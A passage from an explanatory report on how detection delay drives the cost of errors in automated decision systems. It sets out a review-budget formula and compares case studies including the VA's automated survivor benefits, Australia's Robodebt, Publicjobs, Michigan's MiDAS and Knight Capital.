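| 3% | 2,000 | 1.2 days | $120,000 |

*H* also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the operator bears only a tenth of the $50 and its customers bear the rest, the number of reviews that minimizes the operator's own costs falls from 460 a day to about 150. The combined cost to the operator and its customers is then almost 75% higher than it would be with 460 reviews. A regulator that makes operators compensate people for wrong decisions therefore also gives operators a reason to review more.

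The most serious omission is harm that money doesn't measure, such as illness, fear or a missed medical treatment. Putting a price on these only hides the problem, but managers can at least work out what price their present budget assumes. Solving the formula for *H* gives

*H* = *r* × *n*² ÷ (λ × *K*)

With 500 reviews a day and the overall chart, *H* is about $34,000 a day, or $58 per wrong decision. If each wrong decision leaves a family without rent money, $58 is far too low, and the managers should review more than the formula recommends or stop making such decisions automatically.

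The formula works only if reviewers can recognize the error. If their instructions contain the same mistake as the system, *K* is infinite, and increasing the review budget won't help them find it. Something similar happened in a US benefits program.

### Automated survivor benefits

The VA, the US agency in the dispute over Automated Decision Support, also pays monthly benefits to the families of veterans who die from a service-related illness or injury. In May 2020 it began phasing in a separate program that can grant these claims without human involvement. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) explains that the program extracts data from scanned documents and applies predefined rules. The program sends staff any claim it can't grant. The review doesn't mention a learned model.

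In *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, Nieberg (2026) describes one of the cases. A veteran died of hypertension in 2023, and the program approved $22,692 two days after the family applied. Linking hypertension to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, would have required a medical opinion.

The Inspector General's staff checked 160 of about 8,100 automatic grants from September 2023 through August 2024 and found nine that led to wrong payments. Half of the sample was hypertension claims, which early tests had suggested were riskier, though they made up only about an eighth of all the grants. The office weighted the results to correct for this. Its best estimate was 418 wrong grants and $6.7 million in wrong payments, but because the sample contained only nine errors, the 90% interval for the amount ran from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The office therefore published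 cautious minimums of 190 grants and $2.7 million, which include both underpayments and overpayments.

Nearly all the decisions or letters also lacked something that the law or the VA's manual required, such as a full list of the evidence. In April 2020, just before the phase-in, an analyst had reported that the program's decisions listed only the death certificate. The VA closed that report within the month without acting, on the grounds that the letter to the family would mention the application. Four years later, the program's decisions still left out the other evidence.

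More reviews of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem with the letters, because the VA's checklist for automatic decisions didn't cover everything the letters had to contain. It covered whether the program had read the data correctly, followed its rules and granted the right claims. The VA replied that its checklist for manual claims is meant to find differences between staff members, which an automatic system doesn't have. That is a fair point about consistency, but a program can apply a faulty rule consistently. The wrong payments are harder to explain by gaps in the checklist, because it did cover whether each grant was correct.

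The VA maintains that the automatic decisions comply with the law, although its own quality staff agreed with the VA Office of Inspector General about the errors it identified. The VA has moved to revise the checklist, and in July 2026 the office closed its recommendation to do so. The recommendation to strengthen the automation remained open.

The $2.7 million is a poor estimate of the total cost of the delay because it covers only one year of a program that had been running since 2020, and the office didn't establish when the payment errors began. A wrongly granted monthly benefit also continues until someone stops it. When the office checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, about six months after it first briefed the VA, it found similar errors.

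### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how expensive a failure can become when people notice it early but the operator carries on. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the claim. From July 2015, the welfare agency Centrelink compared people's reported income with their tax records. It often divided the tax figure evenly into fortnightly amounts and treated these as their actual income, without evidence of when they had earned it.

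Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they correctly claim benefits. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while receiving benefits. The formula was wrong from the first day and did not change, so a chart used to detect a rise in errors would have stayed flat.

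The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, says that ministers dismissed concerns from victims, public servants, community organizations and lawyers for almost five years. The statement came from a rival party, but the regulator's summary also shows that nearly three years passed between the public criticism and the end of the practice.

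AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. If it had recovered the money at an even pace, about A$490 million of that would have come after 2016. The true share could be higher or lower, but the scheme ran mostly after the warnings were public, and better detection could not have prevented the harm done in that period.

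The cost of repair then grew in stages. The government agreed to a first settlement in 2020, which paid former recipients about A$112 million in 2022, in addition to refunds and canceled debts. A public inquiry later uncovered evidence that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients asked for permission to appeal, arguing that this evidence made the first settlement unfair. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the court approved a new settlement on June 23, 2026. It adds A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

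The administration budget is large because someone has to assess what happened to each person years ago. Eligible people can choose a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually. The lawyers running the process expect the individual payments to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion. According to inquiry figures reported by AAP, it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The new settlement could nearly double that loss.

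Even these sums leave out much of the harm. Under the settlement, people can claim up to A$50,000 for an illness or injury that a debt contributed to. Relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. These payments don't measure what a life or a person's health is worth. The Attorney-General told parliament that the scheme's most significant cost could not be measured in money (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice*).

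The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that officials identify appeals that raise wider legal questions and bring them to senior staff. Bringing those appeals to senior staff would probably have helped more than extra reviews by Centrelink, because one successful challenge to the averaging formula called into question every other debt that relied on it.

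### Five cases compared

Publicjobs, Ireland's public recruitment service, gave 12,656 applicants for clerical jobs wrong scores and rankings in 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Publicjobs apologises to 12,000 job applicants for 'administrative error'* reports that two of the six scenario questions on the form were not the new ones intended. According to the minutes of the Public Appointments Service (2026), the service then marked candidates partly against the version they should have seen.

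According to The Irish Times' *Recruitment blunder ‘seemed avoidable’ and likely to damage reputation, Publicjobs says* (2026), one candidate emailed on April 1 after getting different scores for the same questions in two competitions. The candidate's comparison was close to a replay test, but publicjobs only put that candidate on a list for rechecking. After a second email two weeks later, staff checked everyone's scores and found them all wrong. The two-week delay didn't produce more wrong scores because publicjobs had already marked the whole batch, but a longer delay could have led it to interview the wrong people.

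Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automatic accusations and found that about 93% were wrong.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, so that server used an old function and kept sending orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

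| Case | Onset | Discovery or stop | Who noticed | Cases affected | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor benefits | Unknown; automation began May 2020 | VA briefed March 2025 | Inspector General | At least 190 grants in one year | At least $2.7 million in wrong payments that year |
| Publicjobs | By April 1, 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | A candidate | 12,656 people | Not published |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Heavy criticism by end of 2016; averaging stopped November 2019 | Recipients, staff, community groups and lawyers | 381,000 people who wrongly paid | A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million, besides refunds |
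| MiDAS | October 2013 | Fully automatic accusations ended in 2015 | Claimants and their lawyers | About 21,000 accusations | $20 million settlement, besides refunds |
| Knight Capital | August 1, 2012 | About 45 minutes later | Automatic emails had mentioned an error before trading began, but staff did not act on them | Over 4 million trades | Over $460 million lost |

As far as the official accounts show, all five cases involved fixed rules or ordinary software rather than a learned model. They are still useful for studying delay, because a repeated mistake does the same harm whether a person wrote the rule or a model learned it. But a learned model's mistakes may be harder to trace, so they could take longer to fix.

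The last column mixes different kinds of cost, including wrong payments, court settlements and trading losses. A settlement reflects both the harm and what the parties would accept. The number of people affected can also differ between sources. A minister quoted by The New Daily (2023) put Robodebt's victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister's statement gave more than 500,000. Some of the difference probably comes from people who received a debt notice but never paid.

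### A cost curve or a list of disasters

In these five cases, a longer delay did not always mean a higher cost. Knight Capital's failure lasted less than an hour and cost over $460 million, while the wrong survivor payments continued for at least a year and cost perhaps $7 million in that time.

The explanation is probably how such cases become public. Investigators and journalists mostly write about failures that did a lot of damage, and the damage depends on both the delay and the harm per day. Suppose a failure gets a public report only if it costs at least $1 million. One like the running example would qualify after 35 days of modest daily harm, and one that loses $10 million a minute would qualify after six seconds. Short failures therefore become public only if they do extreme harm per minute. Even if costs rise with delay, a collection of published cases could show no rise, or even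 a fall.

The same selection distorts how the early warnings look. Four of the five cases had a warning that seems obvious now, such as the candidate's email of April 1 or the messages to Knight's staff. But a recruitment service must get many emails from disappointed candidates, and most of those scores are presumably right. The value of such a warning depends on how many similar ones were false alarms, as with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Publicjobs could probably have followed up every email from a disappointed candidate with little effort, because comparing one candidate's marks with the scoring key should take a few minutes.

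Public bodies are also overrepresented in the table, because inspectors general, courts and public inquiries can force an agency to disclose its mistakes, while a company can often repair a failure quietly. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish the accounts discussed in earlier sections, but neither gave a cost. The absence of learned models from the table is therefore not evidence that they fail less often or less expensively.

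Complete incident records would be much better evidence, because they include the failures that staff caught early. Microsoft has such records, but neither the study of its Gandalf system nor the one by Chen and colleagues reports what each incident cost.

An operator can draw its own curve from a single look-back, without waiting for others to publish theirs. Staff can sort the wrong decisions by date and record how much money and work each one took to correct. If a two-month-old error takes no more to correct than one from yesterday, the straight line is a fair description for that system. If older errors take more, the operator can find the age at which the increase begins and set its acceptable detection delay below that.
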